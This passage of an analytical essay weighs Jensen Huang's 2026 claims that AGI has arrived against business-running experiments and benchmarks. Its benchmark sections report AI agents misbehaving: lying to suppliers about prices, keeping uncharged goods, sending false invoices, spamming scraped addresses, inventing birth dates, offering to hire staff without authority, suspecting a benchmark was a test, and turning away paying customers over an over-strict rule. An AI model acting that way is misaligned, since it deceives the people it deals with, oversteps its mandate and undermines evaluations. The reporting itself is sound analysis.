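Reports also disagree about the release date. TechSpot and Barrientos give March 22, 2026, which was a Sunday, but Benzinga says Monday and a podcast directory's entry for Fridman's *Jensen Huang* (2026) gives March 23. The official episode page has no date. Both dates could be right if Fridman released the episode on Sunday evening in America, when it was already Monday in Europe.

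### Did he walk it back?

Several journalists thought Huang made a bold claim and then retreated from it. Tom's Guide says he "walked back" the statement a bit, TechSpot says he was "quickly softening the claim", and Kahn says he "hedged". They point to his remarks "you didn't say forever" and "zero percent".

Alternatively, Huang may have taken Fridman's criterion literally from the start. Mashable's *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang says AGI is here* (2026) describes his answer as one in which the AI doesn't have to manage people or sustain a business and "just needs to hit a billion dollars once".

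The order of the conversation favors the literal reading, at least for "you didn't say forever". Huang asked "A good one or a one?" before he declared that AGI had arrived, so he was already wondering how bad the company could be. When he said a few seconds later that the company didn't have to last, he was explaining his answer, since no criticism had yet given him reason to regret it. Fridman then gave him an easy chance to retreat by warning that the statement would excite a lot of people, but Huang responded with more examples.

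Huang's "zero percent" remark about AI building Nvidia came at least a minute after the declaration, and nobody had asked about building Nvidia. It limits his claim, and someone who heard only "we've achieved AGI" would be right to feel that he had taken much of it back. But he didn't withdraw anything he had said about the billion-dollar company. TechSpot reports that he conceded today's AI may not match human capability, which he doesn't say anywhere in the exchange. Most people couldn't build Nvidia either, so an AI that can't do it might still match most people.

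The literal reading also has a weakness, because Huang took only some of Fridman's words literally. He relied on Fridman having said "a billion" and not "forever", but he passed over "successful", "worth" and "manage". Taken literally, those words describe a company that did well, had a team and was worth over a billion dollars to a buyer, and Huang's app did not fit any part of that description.

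On balance, Huang does not seem to have "walked back" his claim. He confidently answered an easy version of the question and made clear almost immediately how easy it was. AInauten reports that he again spoke of having "achieved AGI" on an Nvidia earnings call in August 2026, although he almost immediately dismissed the milestone as "senseless".

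## Can an AI start and run a billion-dollar company?

Nobody had shown by March 2026 that an AI could meet Fridman's criterion, and nobody has since. When Huang answered "now", the best real-world evidence came from a few office vending machines that an AI ran with a lot of human help. By December, AI models could think up a business, put it online and sell something to a stranger within about three days, but all 15 businesses in the main experiment lost money.

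Fridman wanted an AI that could innovate, find customers, sell to them, manage, and build a team of agents and people. Of these abilities, researchers have tested management the longest, by having AI run a small business that somebody else set up.

### Managing a shop

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, let Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the first phase, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the shop for about a month and lost money. Staff talked it into selling them tungsten cubes at a heavy loss, and at one point it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

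The second phase went better, according to Anthropic's follow-up report, also called *Project Vend* (December 2025). Claudius now ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. It had software that showed what it had paid for each item, a browser for checking suppliers' prices, and a way to collect payment before ordering. Anthropic also made it follow procedures, such as researching the price and delivery time of a newly requested product instead of guessing optimistically. The business expanded to New York and London, and money-losing weeks largely disappeared.

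Claudius still showed poor judgment in unusual situations. It was ready to sign a contract fixing the January price of a large quantity of onions until an employee pointed out that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. When another employee reported shoplifting, Claudius offered to hire the employee as a security officer for $10 an hour, although it had no authority to hire anyone and the wage was below California's minimum.

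People rescued Claudius from these situations, delivered the goods and stocked the shelves. Claudius also had to check with a human before every purchase. Anthropic thought AI agents were "on the cusp" of running a business by themselves but couldn't do it yet. That assessment may be slightly generous, because most of Claudius's customers worked in the building and it never had to find them.

A simulation can test a model without human helpers. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs an imaginary vending machine for a year. It finds suppliers on the internet, haggles with them by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. Sales depend on the season, the weather and the price. Some suppliers try to cheat, others go out of business, and customers can demand refunds. The run ends early if the model fails to pay the $2 daily fee for more than ten days in a row. A full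 year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, so a model that loses track of its plans will do badly.

Claude Opus 4.6, one of the leading models when Huang spoke, ended the simulated year with an average of $8,018. By September GPT-6 Astra averaged $15,515. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* gives Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, so Opus 4.6 reached about 13% of that and Astra about 25%. Both models made a profit in the simulation, and Astra would still have made one after paying the $810 that Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives as the cost of running it for the year. But the $63,000 estimate assumes a good strategy, and an ordinary shopkeeper might earn much less.

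Some models made part of their money dishonestly. Claude Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged about 21% less than it actually had. GPT-6 Sol, which averaged $14,428, kept goods that suppliers had forgotten to charge for. A billion-dollar company deals with auditors, regulators and suppliers with lawyers, so these practices would probably cost it more than they earned.

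Another weakness of the simulation is that a model may recognize it. Claude Fable 5.2 came only 12th in November. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a report from a Chinese AI news outlet, recounts that the model remembered reading the benchmark's paper. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that customers' complaints were exam questions. Its orders were also too small to get wholesale prices. Two weeks later, the same model easily outsold its rivals with real customers.

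### Finding an idea and someone to pay for it

Fridman's AI would have to start without the product, location and passers-by that a vending machine comes with. Andon Labs tested this kind of start in December 2026 with Make Me a Million-Bench. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes the design. Three models each started five real businesses, with $1,000 for each business. Every business had a bank account, a debit card, a way to take payments, web hosting, email and a browser, and the model could create sub-agents to help. The models couldn't send unsolicited messages, and they had to deliver within 24 hours and offer something that customers couldn't get just by asking a chatbot.

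| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

Andon Labs ranked the models by profit, so GPT-6.2 Astra won without selling anything. It calculated that doing nothing would be most profitable, spent only $65 per business on advertising, and applied the delivery rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers. 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026) reports that Andon Labs attributed this inaction more to pessimism than to data. Astra was right that trying would lose more money than doing nothing within the 77 hours, but that strategy would not build a billion-dollar company.

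In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, Claude Fable 5.2's businesses included Rescheck Desk, which took in $316 from four sales of reports that builders need for energy-code permits, and Same Day Funeral Programs, which took in $338 from two sales. These are sensible ideas, since a grieving family might well pay $169 to have programs ready the same day. Like the ideas of many human founders, they are modest innovations that slightly vary existing services.

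Fable was weaker at turning interest into sales. All 12 sales in the experiment came through Google Ads. About 1.7% of the people who clicked on Fable's ads bought something, compared with a typical rate of about 4% for human-run businesses.

Fable's five businesses took in $698 and lost $1,013 in total, so they spent about $1,711. If 4% of the same visitors had bought something, at the same average price, revenue would have been about $1,642. The businesses would then have lost roughly $14 each instead of $203, assuming the extra orders cost nothing to fill. Andon Labs's claim that AI models are getting close to running a profitable business is therefore plausible, but its accounts leave out the cost of running the models, which it did not publish.

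A profitable business would still be very far from Fridman's $1 billion threshold. At the pace of those 77 hours, one of Fable's businesses would take in about $16,000 a year. Even at Nvidia's high ratio of market value to revenue, a company would need to take in about $54 million a year to be worth $1 billion. Most human founders wouldn't have much to show for their first three days either, and the test was too short to establish how large these businesses might have become.

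An earlier experiment with fewer rules went worse. For Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), researchers gave each of seven leading models $300 and a computer and told them to make as much money as possible in 72 hours, but they made nothing. Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its providers blocked it, so it began sending strangers invoices, totaling more than $12,000, for work it hadn't done. The researchers voided the invoices immediately. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses from an online forum and spammed them. Muse put itself to sleep for over 40 hours straight.

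AI seems better at making a deal once there is a willing buyer. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents traded goods for Anthropic's staff in an office marketplace, posting items, making offers and closing deals without asking their owners for approval. However, everyone in that market had joined to trade. The weak results from real customers suggest that finding people who want a product they have never heard of is harder for AI.

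### Building a team

The AI Fridman described would also hire and direct others. Anthropic tried something like this in the second phase of Project Vend by giving Claudius a manager, another Claude model named Seymour Cash. The manager set sales targets, and Claudius needed its approval for financial decisions. After the manager was added, discounts fell by about 80% and Claudius gave away half as many items.

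However, Cash tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. It refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently, but approved about eight times as many. Some nights the two agents had long exchanges about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic suspected that the shop had become profitable despite Cash's work as chief executive. Cash and Claudius ran on the same underlying model, so Cash tended to have the same blind spots as the agent it was supposed to correct. A third agent, Clothius, was more useful because it designed and ordered custom clothing and other merchandise, which let Claudius concentrate on food and drinks.

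Dividing up the work seems to help more than adding a supervising agent of the same kind. This counts against Huang's hope that agents will improve by creating sub-agents, since copies of a model that makes poor decisions about onions will probably all make the same mistake.

A team of agents also has to do good work. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real paid freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when the benchmark was introduced (Mazeika et al., 2025). In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

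This is the strongest evidence that the answer to Fridman's question is changing. In October 2025 an agent that handed out 40 such projects to other agents could expect one good result, and by November 2026 it could expect 16 or 17. But companies often need several projects to be good at once. If a launch depended on five projects, each with an independent 41.3% chance of meeting the standard, all five would meet it only about 1.2% of the time. A good manager could raise that figure a lot by noticing bad work and sending it back, but Seymour Cash was bad at this.

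The index also leaves out the hardest part of a young company's work, because it starts after a client has decided what to buy and agreed to pay.

No experiment here gave an AI the power to recruit and lead human staff over a long period. Claudius's attempt to hire a guard came about as close as any. Faisal reports that in Make Me a Million-Bench, GPT-6.2 Astra asked for human help 21 times and refused to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf. Gemini 4 Neon did more by itself, but it twice made up a birth date to get through a sign-up form. Claude Fable 5.2 refused to make one up, which is more honest but can leave a business waiting for a person.

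### One person and a lot of AI

Companies with one human owner and no employees come closer to the size Fridman had in mind. Ben Broca founded one in Sausalito, California, in December 2025. It sells AI tools to entrepreneurs, and by August 2026 it had 10,000 paying customers and was on track for $10 million in revenue that year, according to *AI助力“一人公司”崛起* (2026), an article in the Chinese finance publication 国际投行研究报告. At Nvidia's ratio of value to revenue, it would be worth about $185 million, less than a fifth of the $1 billion Fridman asked for.

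Broca's AI does much of the work that employees at a software company do. It answers email, writes and fixes code, signs up new users, handles customer requests and issues refunds when something goes wrong. But Broca started the company and says he makes the decisions alone, so the AI's role looks more like that of his staff than that of a founder.

Fridman's wording leaves room for argument because he allowed "some humans" on the team. A reasonable test is what the company would do if Broca left for a year. If it would launch new products and find new customers, his AI is running it. If it would only keep serving its existing customers, Broca is still doing the innovating and most of the managing, even if that takes him only an hour a day.

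A company with no employees may still need a lot of human work, because a headcount doesn't include the owner's unpaid supervision. When the economist Basil Halperin asked GPT-5.6 to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify, it succeeded, but he told Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, that he had to sit "babysitting it for three hours".

Businesses like Broca's are becoming more common. 国际投行研究报告 cites an analysis by the payments company Stripe, which found that the number of one-person businesses on its platform with over $1 million in yearly revenue doubled between 2023 and 2025, and the number with over $10 million nearly tripled. AI is a plausible cause, though these counts can't separate its effect from other things that make it easier to sell online. The press is also discussing much smaller companies than Fridman's billion-dollar one. As late as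 November 2026, International Business Times ran an article titled *The Next Million-Dollar Company Could Have Just One Employee* (2026).

In September Roytburg put the question to Gil Luria, head of technology research at the investment firm D.A. Davidson. Luria thought that GPT-6 Astra could build a billion-dollar company in theory, but said "it's a hypothetical" until one person with an AI model, or an agent alone, builds one. A person and an AI doing so together would be a remarkable achievement, but only an agent doing so alone would clearly meet the company criterion.

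### What would one lucky hit prove?

If an agent produced the viral app Huang described and investors briefly valued it at over $1 billion, we would want to know whether the agent was good at building companies or just lucky.

If 100,000 agents each launch an app with a one in 100,000 chance of a billion-dollar hit, the chance of at least one hit is:

1 − 0.99999^100,000 ≈ 1 − 0.37 = 0.63

The chance that at least one agent succeeds is about 63%, although on average 99,999 of the 100,000 fail. At $1,000 per agent, the scheme would cost $100 million and produce an average of one company worth $1 billion, so it could be a good investment if the owner sold the company in time.

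Now compare them with skilled agents that each have a one in ten chance of a hit. Say we start out thinking there is only a 1% chance that today's agents are skilled. How far a success should change our minds depends on how we came to hear about it:

| What we learn | Chance of this if agents are skilled | Chance of this if they are not | Our new estimate that they are skilled |
|---|---|---|---|
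| At least one of 100,000 agents had a hit | Almost 100% | 63% | 1.6% |
| One agent, chosen in advance, had a hit | 10% | 0.001% | 99% |

The app and its value are the same in both rows. In the first row, the app's success is hardly any evidence of the agents' ability, because a hit was likely even if all of them were hopeless. In the second, it is close to conclusive evidence. Huang's example belongs in the first row, since he imagined large numbers of people sending out agents and one app taking off "out of the blue".

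We would learn even more from the number of failures. If the agents were skilled, 100,000 of them would produce about 10,000 hits, so getting only one would be excellent evidence that they were not. But newspapers would cover the one hit, and hardly anyone would hear about the 99,999 failures. Make Me a Million-Bench is informative despite its small size because Andon Labs chose the models beforehand and published all 15 results.

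Even a skilled agent might not be generally intelligent. A program that trades shares can make money for years without being able to write a letter, and an agent could likewise be good only at making cute apps. We would have to check what else it could do, as we would with an AI that passes a bar exam.

Fridman's criterion would be a better test of ability if the company had to last. If a lasting company had to get 20 difficult decisions right, an agent with no judgment and a 50% chance on each would have about a one-in-a-million chance of getting them all right. There would be only about a 9% chance that even one of 100,000 such agents would succeed. Real companies survive some bad decisions, and one decision affects the next, so the true numbers would be different. But a long record is much harder to explain by luck than the couple of good months that Huang's app needed.

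## Does the March 2026 declaration fit Huang's earlier positions?

Huang's March 2026 declaration neither contradicts nor fulfills his 2023 and 2024 forecasts, because the forecasts were about AI doing well on tests and the declaration was about AI building a company. Part of this change came before he spoke to Fridman, since he had stopped using tests as his standard by November 2025.

| Statement | Who proposed the criterion | Criterion | Threshold | Timing | Forecast or declaration |
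|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DealBook, November 29, 2023 | Huang | A set of basic intelligence tests | "Fairly competitive" with a normal human | Within five years | Forecast |
| Stanford, March 1, 2024 | Huang | Every test on a list | Do well | About five years | Forecast |
| GTC, March 19, 2024 | Huang | A set of tests, such as bar and pre-medical exams | Do very well, or maybe 8% better than most people | Within five years | Forecast |
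| London, November 6, 2025 | Huang, after Murgia asked about equaling a human | General intelligence that people can apply to useful work | "Enough" | Now | Declaration, but not of "AGI" by name |
| Fridman's podcast, March 2026 | Fridman | Start, grow and run a technology company | Worth over $1 billion, though Huang said it need not last | Now | Declaration |

### What stayed the same

Huang has usually wanted a definition before giving a date. In 2024 he told his Stanford audience that "you need to know what the definition of success is", SIEPR reported. Fridman began by crediting him with this idea, and Huang again asked for specifics with the question "A good one or a one?" TweakTown's *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang says AGI has been now been 'achieved'* reports in its opening summary that he believes AGI has arrived "depending on its definition". That is a fair account of the exchange, although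 Fridman, not Huang, said that AGI's timeline depended on the definition.

The exception is London, where Huang gave no definition and told Murgia, "You decide." Letting each listener decide is almost the opposite of his position in 2024, when, according to SIEPR, he said there needed to be a consensus about what it means for AI to achieve human intelligence.

Huang also still thinks we can judge whether AI has reached a goal once someone has specified it. When Shoven asked him about human-level intelligence, he said "we're not sure", but when Fridman gave him a dollar figure, he answered immediately. Fridman hadn't specified how long the company had to last, though, and Huang interpreted that omission in the AI's favor. About seven minutes after the declaration, in the Lex Fridman Podcast transcript, Huang says that he deliberately under-specifies Nvidia's strategies so that his employees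 can improve on them. This may be a good way to lead 43,000 people, but milestones need more precise definitions.

Huang has also never claimed that AI equals the best human achievement across the board. In 2023 he compared it with a normal person, and at GTC with most people. In March 2026 he put the chance of 100,000 agents building Nvidia at "zero percent". Kahn jokingly proposes a new standard, "artificial Jensen intelligence" (AJI), which Huang would agree AI has failed to meet. The Stanford standard is beyond any one person, since nobody does well on every exam in law, medicine and history, but Huang only forecast that AI would reach it. He makes much stronger claims about single tasks. About a minute and a half after the "zero percent" remark, he called computer vision "completely superhuman".

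Huang has also kept feelings out of his definition of AGI. At GTC he reportedly found the date harder to predict if AGI meant software that becomes sentient. In 2026 he told Fridman that AI would be able to recognize and understand an emotion such as anxiety, but that he didn't think his chips would feel it. So when he said we had achieved AGI, he wasn't claiming that a machine had become sentient.

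### What changed

The most obvious change is from exam results to money. Unlike an exam score, which depends mainly on the candidate, a company's value also depends on what other people will pay for it. Suppose an agent's company is worth $1.1 billion on Monday, and on Tuesday the stock market falls by 10% and the company's value falls with it, to $990 million. The agent met the $1 billion threshold on Monday and missed it on Tuesday without becoming any less capable. With a bar exam, this could happen only if the examiners changed the pass mark.

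The range of abilities also narrowed, from a long list of tests across many subjects to a hit app, which needs one good idea and some luck. Kahn notes that building a business may not require every human mental skill, but Huang did most of the narrowing, because his example used only some of the abilities Fridman had listed.

Huang also went from forecasting AGI to declaring that it exists. At Stanford he said "I'm guessing", which is reasonable for something five years away. A declaration needs better evidence, because if AGI already exists, we should be able to look at it, but the example Huang offered was an app that nobody had built.

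Finally, Huang's March 2026 statement is much easier to quote without its condition. The DealBook sentence, which Hermiston Herald gives in full, opens with "If we define AGI as" and describes the tests before giving the five-year forecast, so a reporter would have to cut the sentence in half to drop the condition. "I think we've achieved AGI" is a complete sentence, and its condition is in the interviewer's question, more than half a minute earlier. Tom's Guide presents the quotation as his answer to when AGI might arrive, then explains AGI as AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence across a wide range of tasks, and never mentions the billion-dollar threshold.

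Huang knew that reporters might leave out the definition, since he had complained at GTC that they left out his standard. A cautious speaker would have repeated Fridman's definition in the answer. He may not have been so careful in 2024 either. In the translated *On-site Interview with Huang Renxun*, he first asks for a definition, but then says he believes in AGI, "maybe within 5 years", before describing any tests.

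Huang's account of intelligence also changed, though this has been less noticed. In 2024 he told Shoven that he wasn't sure how to specify all of a person's intelligence yet. In the Lex Fridman Podcast transcript, about 17 minutes after the declaration, he says that intelligence is "not a mysterious word". He defines it as a loop of perception, understanding, reasoning and planning, and calls it "a functional thing". He thinks humanity, which for him includes character, compassion and determination, has not been specified in this way.

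This looks like a real change of mind, though Huang's "yet" in 2024 had allowed for one. The definition would also have given him a better argument for AGI than the 50-cent app, because he had said in 2025 that AI could now reason. But it sets no threshold, so he would still have had to say how well a machine must take in information, reason and plan, and across how many subjects. A chess program takes in the position, reasons about the possible moves and plans ahead, and hardly anyone would call it an AGI.

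### Can two conditional statements contradict each other?

On the most charitable reading, Huang has been consistent, because he attached a different condition to each answer. Suppose a mother says her son will be tall within five years if "tall" means six feet. Two years later, when he is five foot four, a friend asks when he will be tall if "tall" means taller than his sister, and she replies, "He's tall now." She hasn't contradicted herself or changed her forecast, but anyone who hears only that reply will get the wrong idea.

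Huang's two statements work in the same way:

- If AGI means doing about as well as a normal person on a set of tests, it will arrive by November 2028.
- If AGI means being able to build a billion-dollar technology company, it has arrived.

Either could be true or false regardless of the other. Huang left out the "if" in March 2026, but this matters little because people normally answer a question in the sense the asker intended.

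Statements with different conditions can conflict only if meeting one condition requires meeting the other. For example, someone who says that no AI will pass a bar exam before 2029 can't consistently say in 2026 that AI can do everything it takes to become a lawyer, because that includes passing the exam.

An AI that could start and run a company might well meet the DealBook standard, because it would need a good deal of basic intelligence to sell, manage and innovate. That wouldn't contradict the DealBook forecast, which allowed for 2026. The Stanford forecast is harder to reconcile, because Nellis reported it as "in as little as five years", which makes five years the minimum. But the Stanford list of tests included specialized subjects that a company founder doesn't need. An AI could run a software company and still fail a medical exam, as most software executives would. An AI able to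 run a company in 2026 therefore wouldn't contradict the Stanford forecast either.

Huang's statements can be read as consistent, but this doesn't tell us much, because it is hard to be inconsistent about AGI when each answer can use a different definition. He could also have said that AGI arrived in 1997, if it means beating the world chess champion, and that it will never arrive, if it means never making a mistake. All these statements are compatible, but we can't use them to predict when a machine will be able to do what people do.

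Huang has been much less consistent about what AGI is. At GTC he wanted people to agree on a specific definition with standardized tests, according to Maruccia. Two years later he accepted a definition that Fridman himself called "ridiculous", without objecting to it or mentioning the tests. He doesn't seem to have kept to that definition either, because in September 2026 he declared AGI again in response to the launch of GPT-6 Astra (TechSpot, 2026).

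### Is building a company easier than passing the tests?

Other journalists thought Huang had lowered the standard for AGI. Barrientos wrote that calling temporary viral success "general intelligence" stretches the definition, under a headline that accused Huang of "redefining AGI". TechSpot (2026) described his version of AGI as "a momentary commercial threshold" instead of a durable human-level mind.

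Fridman's criterion, taken as he stated it, raised the standard for AGI. Most people who finish law school eventually pass a bar exam, while hardly any founders build a company worth more than a billion dollars. AI results also suggest that the new standard is harder, although what is hard for people isn't always hard for AI (GPT-5 mastered calculus but forgot people's names). GPT-4 passed the bar exam in 2023, and newer models scored above the usual pass mark on gastroenterology questions in 2024. No AI has yet started and run a billion-dollar company, and in December 2026 leading models lost money on all 15 of the small businesses they started for Andon Labs.

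The company criterion is clearly harder to meet than the DealBook standard, which required only results close to a normal person's on tests of basic intelligence. The Stanford standard may be harder than both if we take "every single test" literally.

Huang's own version of the company criterion is another matter. He needed only one app to succeed once, out of however many agents people send out. At Stanford an AI had to do well on *every* test, and now it was enough for *any* agent to have a hit. This makes an enormous difference. Suppose an AI has a 98% chance of doing well on each of 50 exams, and the results are independent of one another. Its chance of doing well on all 50 is:

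0.98^50 ≈ 0.36

This excellent candidate would fail Huang's 2024 Stanford standard nearly two times out of three. But if 100,000 agents each have a one-in-100,000 chance of a billion-dollar hit, at least one will succeed about 63% of the time. The group is therefore more likely to meet his 2026 standard than the candidate is to meet the 2024 one, even though each agent is almost certain to fail.

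Applying this rule to the bar exam shows how lenient the rule is. If 1,000 AIs took the exam, each with an independent 1% chance of passing, and the whole group counted as successful when at least one passed, the chance of success would be 1 − 0.99^1,000, or about 99.996%, yet no state would license the group to practice law.

So Huang did loosen the standard for AGI, but only after Fridman had made it stricter. He loosened it by deciding that the company didn't have to last and that revenue could replace value as the measure. Even then, he had no example of an AI that had met the looser standard.

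Mashable goes further in an article that iwirednews reposted as *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang says AGI is here — sort of* (2026). It compares Huang's March 2026 declaration with his DealBook remarks and finds no consistent theory of machine intelligence in them. In its view, Huang both times defined the threshold in whatever way made "yes, we're there" the easiest answer.

The March 2026 declaration fits Huang's later statements quite well, since he chose a generous standard in London and interpreted Fridman's generously. But it doesn't fit the earlier ones, because he didn't say "we're there" in 2023 or 2024. GPT-4 had passed the bar exam by the time of DealBook, and he could have announced that AI was "fairly competitive" with a normal human. Instead he said AI couldn't do the multi-step reasoning that people are very good at, according to Business Insider India, and put AGI another five years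 away. At Stanford he wouldn't give Shoven, a friendly economist, any date for human-level intelligence, although Shoven had just suggested five years as an option.

Huang also had an easier way to say yes in March 2026 than by citing the app. He could have cited his own definition from DealBook, pointed to the exam results, and said that AI had met it early. He would have had to explain why AI did so badly on the ARC-AGI-3 games that month, but he would have had plenty of real results to discuss. It seems he simply used the definition Fridman gave him.

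Mashable is right, however, that if Huang accepts a new threshold each time, we can't use his answers to measure how far AI has come. Between DealBook and the podcast, his answer went from "within five years" to "now". Some of that change surely reflects better AI, but we can't work out how much, because the threshold changed too. We would have learned more if he had answered the DealBook question again in March 2026, even if his answer had been "another year".

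### Did the break come in London?

Tom's Guide, Benzinga and Mashable all compare the podcast with Huang's DealBook appearance nearly 28 months earlier. None of them mentions his remarks in London, which makes the change look more sudden than it was. Huang had already switched to the present tense there on November 6, 2025, four and a half months before the podcast came out, when he said that "we're already there". On this view, his position changed in London, and he repeated it to Fridman.

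Huang had already moved from exams to business when he spoke in London, where his examples were companies that he said were doing well, such as Cursor and OpenEvidence. TechRadar's *Jensen Huang says AGI doesn’t really matter* reports that he returned to this idea in August 2026, arguing that we should ask whether AI is "doing productive and useful work". Usefulness seems to have been his preferred standard since late 2025. The company criterion came from Fridman, and Huang may have used it only because Fridman asked.

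But two things were new in March 2026. In London, Huang talked about people applying AI: "We're going to apply the technology to solve a lot of very important things," according to The Singju Post's transcript. With Fridman, he imagined an agent that creates the service itself. Cursor's success is evidence that people find AI useful for writing software, but hardly evidence that an AI could have founded Cursor.

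Huang also used the term "AGI" himself on the podcast, which was new. In London he had said that we had "enough general intelligence" for useful applications, and nobody had asked him about "AGI". The change matters because readers apply their own definition of AGI, usually something close to human-level intelligence, whereas "enough general intelligence" at least leads them to ask what it is enough for.

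Huang's claim on the podcast in March differed from his claim in London, but whether it went further depends on what he meant in London. If he meant only that AI was general enough to be useful, he claimed more in March, because a tool can be useful without being able to run anything. If he meant that machines already equaled people, as Murgia's question suggests, he claimed less in March, because a machine equal to a person could do most of what an office worker does in a year and wouldn't have to rely on a lucky success with an app.

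In one respect, Huang's March 2026 declaration was closer to his 2023 position than his London remarks were. Unlike "You decide" in London, it gave an explicit criterion with a number, so we can at least check whether an AI has met it.

Huang's position therefore changed in two steps. In London he talked about present AI rather than future AI, and judged it by its usefulness rather than by exams. On the podcast he added the name "AGI" and the idea of an AI that acts by itself. The first step is the bigger break with his earlier position, because that is when he dropped both the tests and the request for a definition. The second step got most of the attention, presumably because "we've achieved AGI" makes a much better headline than "it's a bit of an academic question".

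### Did the five-year forecast come true early?

In November 2023, Huang forecast AGI within five years, and in March 2026 he said that we had achieved it. This may not mean that his forecast came true more than two and a half years early, or even that he had brought his date forward. However, Tom's Guide says the declaration "marks a shift from his earlier timeline", and Benzinga says it "contrasts with his earlier prediction".

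Both descriptions treat AGI as a single event whose date has moved, and both make the DealBook forecast sound more ambitious than it was. Tom's Guide says Huang expected AGI to outperform humans on intelligence tests, when he had required only "fairly competitive" results. Benzinga replaces the tests with "tasks requiring human-level intelligence", which could include almost anything a person does at work. A reader of either article would think Huang had expected human-level AI by 2028 and now believed it had come early.

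Benzinga also compares Huang's "now" with other people's dates. Andrej Karpathy, who used to run AI at Tesla, thinks AGI is still a decade away. Altman would be surprised if AI that surpasses human capabilities didn't emerge by 2030. Both men may disagree with Huang about the technology, but we can't tell from the dates, because neither was talking, as Huang was, about a company that makes a billion dollars and closes.

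Huang's March 2026 declaration doesn't show that his earlier forecast came true. He had forecast results on tests, but he didn't mention any test or score in his exchange with Fridman about AGI. The timing is not a problem, and according to Business Insider India, Huang had said at DealBook that AI was developing faster than he expected.

Huang's declaration doesn't imply that AI had also met his forecast about tests of basic intelligence. If an AI had built a company by managing people and making good decisions for years, that would be decent evidence that it could do well on such tests. But Huang's example was a hypothetical app, whose success could have been luck. There were also real tests to check the forecast against.

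On those tests in March 2026, AI did well on most written exams but very poorly on the ARC-AGI-3 games. By December, the best models could finish the games too. Huang's DealBook forecast may come true about two years early, or may have already, depending on how well current models remember and learn. The evidence for this would be the test results of late-2026 models, not his answer to Fridman about AGI.

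Judging Huang's claims about companies and exams separately also helps him. Andon Labs' models failed to make a profit in December, which is another reason to doubt his March claim about companies. But that failure doesn't make his forecast about exams any less likely to come true by November 2028.

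## Why did Huang's answer change?

Better AI probably explains why Huang stopped treating AGI as something in the future. Fridman's question explains why his March 2026 answer was about a billion-dollar company. Critics offer a third explanation, that Nvidia makes money when people believe AGI has arrived. That incentive probably affects how he talks about AGI, but it is a weaker explanation for the change than it seems, because he was already selling AI chips in 2023.

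We can compare these explanations by looking at what Huang says when nobody gives him a definition:

| Main reason for the change | What we would expect Huang to do without a definition |
|---|---|
| AI improved | Point to something AI can newly do, and judge it by much the same standard as before |
| Fridman asked an easier question | Ask for a definition, as he did at GTC, or say he isn't sure, as he did at Stanford |
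| Nvidia gains from the claim | Praise AI by whatever standard is handy, and turn to chips and spending |

He talked about AGI without being given a definition at least three times in August and September 2026.

### Three answers without a definition

The first was on August 26, when Nvidia discussed its quarterly results with stock analysts. In the official transcript, NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Ben Reitzes of Melius Research asks what will happen to demand for Nvidia's products once AI can improve itself and once AGI arrives. He mentions that OpenAI thought it could reach AGI by the end of the year, but he doesn't define AGI.

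Huang replied that demand would rise further. Nvidia had about 40,000 employees, and he expected it to have 400,000 or even 4 million AI agents running around the clock. He said agents already improve themselves, loosely speaking, by updating their written instructions after each job. He therefore said that "for many tasks, we could say that we've already achieved AGI", though he found such milestones "kind of senseless at this point". He cared more that AI was doing useful work, that its tokens were profitable, and that more computing power would produce more of them.

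The qualifier "for many tasks" weakens the claim considerably, because an AI that matches people at many tasks but not others may only be on the way to AGI.

Eleven days later, on September 6, Huang dropped the qualification. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, and he wrote on X that "AGI has arrived" and congratulated the company. Kanchwala's *'AGI Has Arrived'* reproduces the five-sentence post in full. It opens with the number of Nvidia chips OpenAI used to train Astra and closes with "400K GPUs coming online next" (GPUs are the processors that do most AI computing). Huang named no test, definition or threshold.

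He also got the number of chips wrong at first. According to Roytburg, he wrote 300,000, deleted the post, and then posted a new figure of about 100,000. Kanchwala takes the new figure to mean 100,000 of Nvidia's NVLink72 systems, but each system is a rack of 72 GPUs, so 100,000 would contain 7.2 million GPUs. Huang must have meant 100,000 GPUs, which would fill about 1,400 racks.

The third occasion was the All-In Summit in mid-September, where a host asked whether we had reached AGI. Huang said he thought we had, according to 龙's *黄仁勋发声*, a Chinese account of the event. He explained that he needs a self-driving car only to drive, not to make him an omelette, and that he considered it superintelligent in that narrow field, with a tenth as many accidents as human drivers. He said the same of AI in protein synthesis and in virtual screening, the search for promising drugs by computer.

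This is almost the opposite of what AGI usually means, since a car that can only drive is a narrow system however well it drives. Huang's own definition at DealBook had required a range of tests.

Fridman's question can't explain any of these answers, since nobody offered Huang an easy definition. He didn't ask for one or say that he was unsure. In August and at the summit he supplied a low standard himself, much as he had in London. Although Fridman chose a billion-dollar company as the test, Huang would quite possibly have said that AGI was here whatever Fridman had asked.

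### Did better AI change his mind?

In 2023 and 2024, Huang was fairly specific about what AI lacked. He told Sorkin that "we can't reason yet", and he told Shoven that AI was bad at "long thinking".

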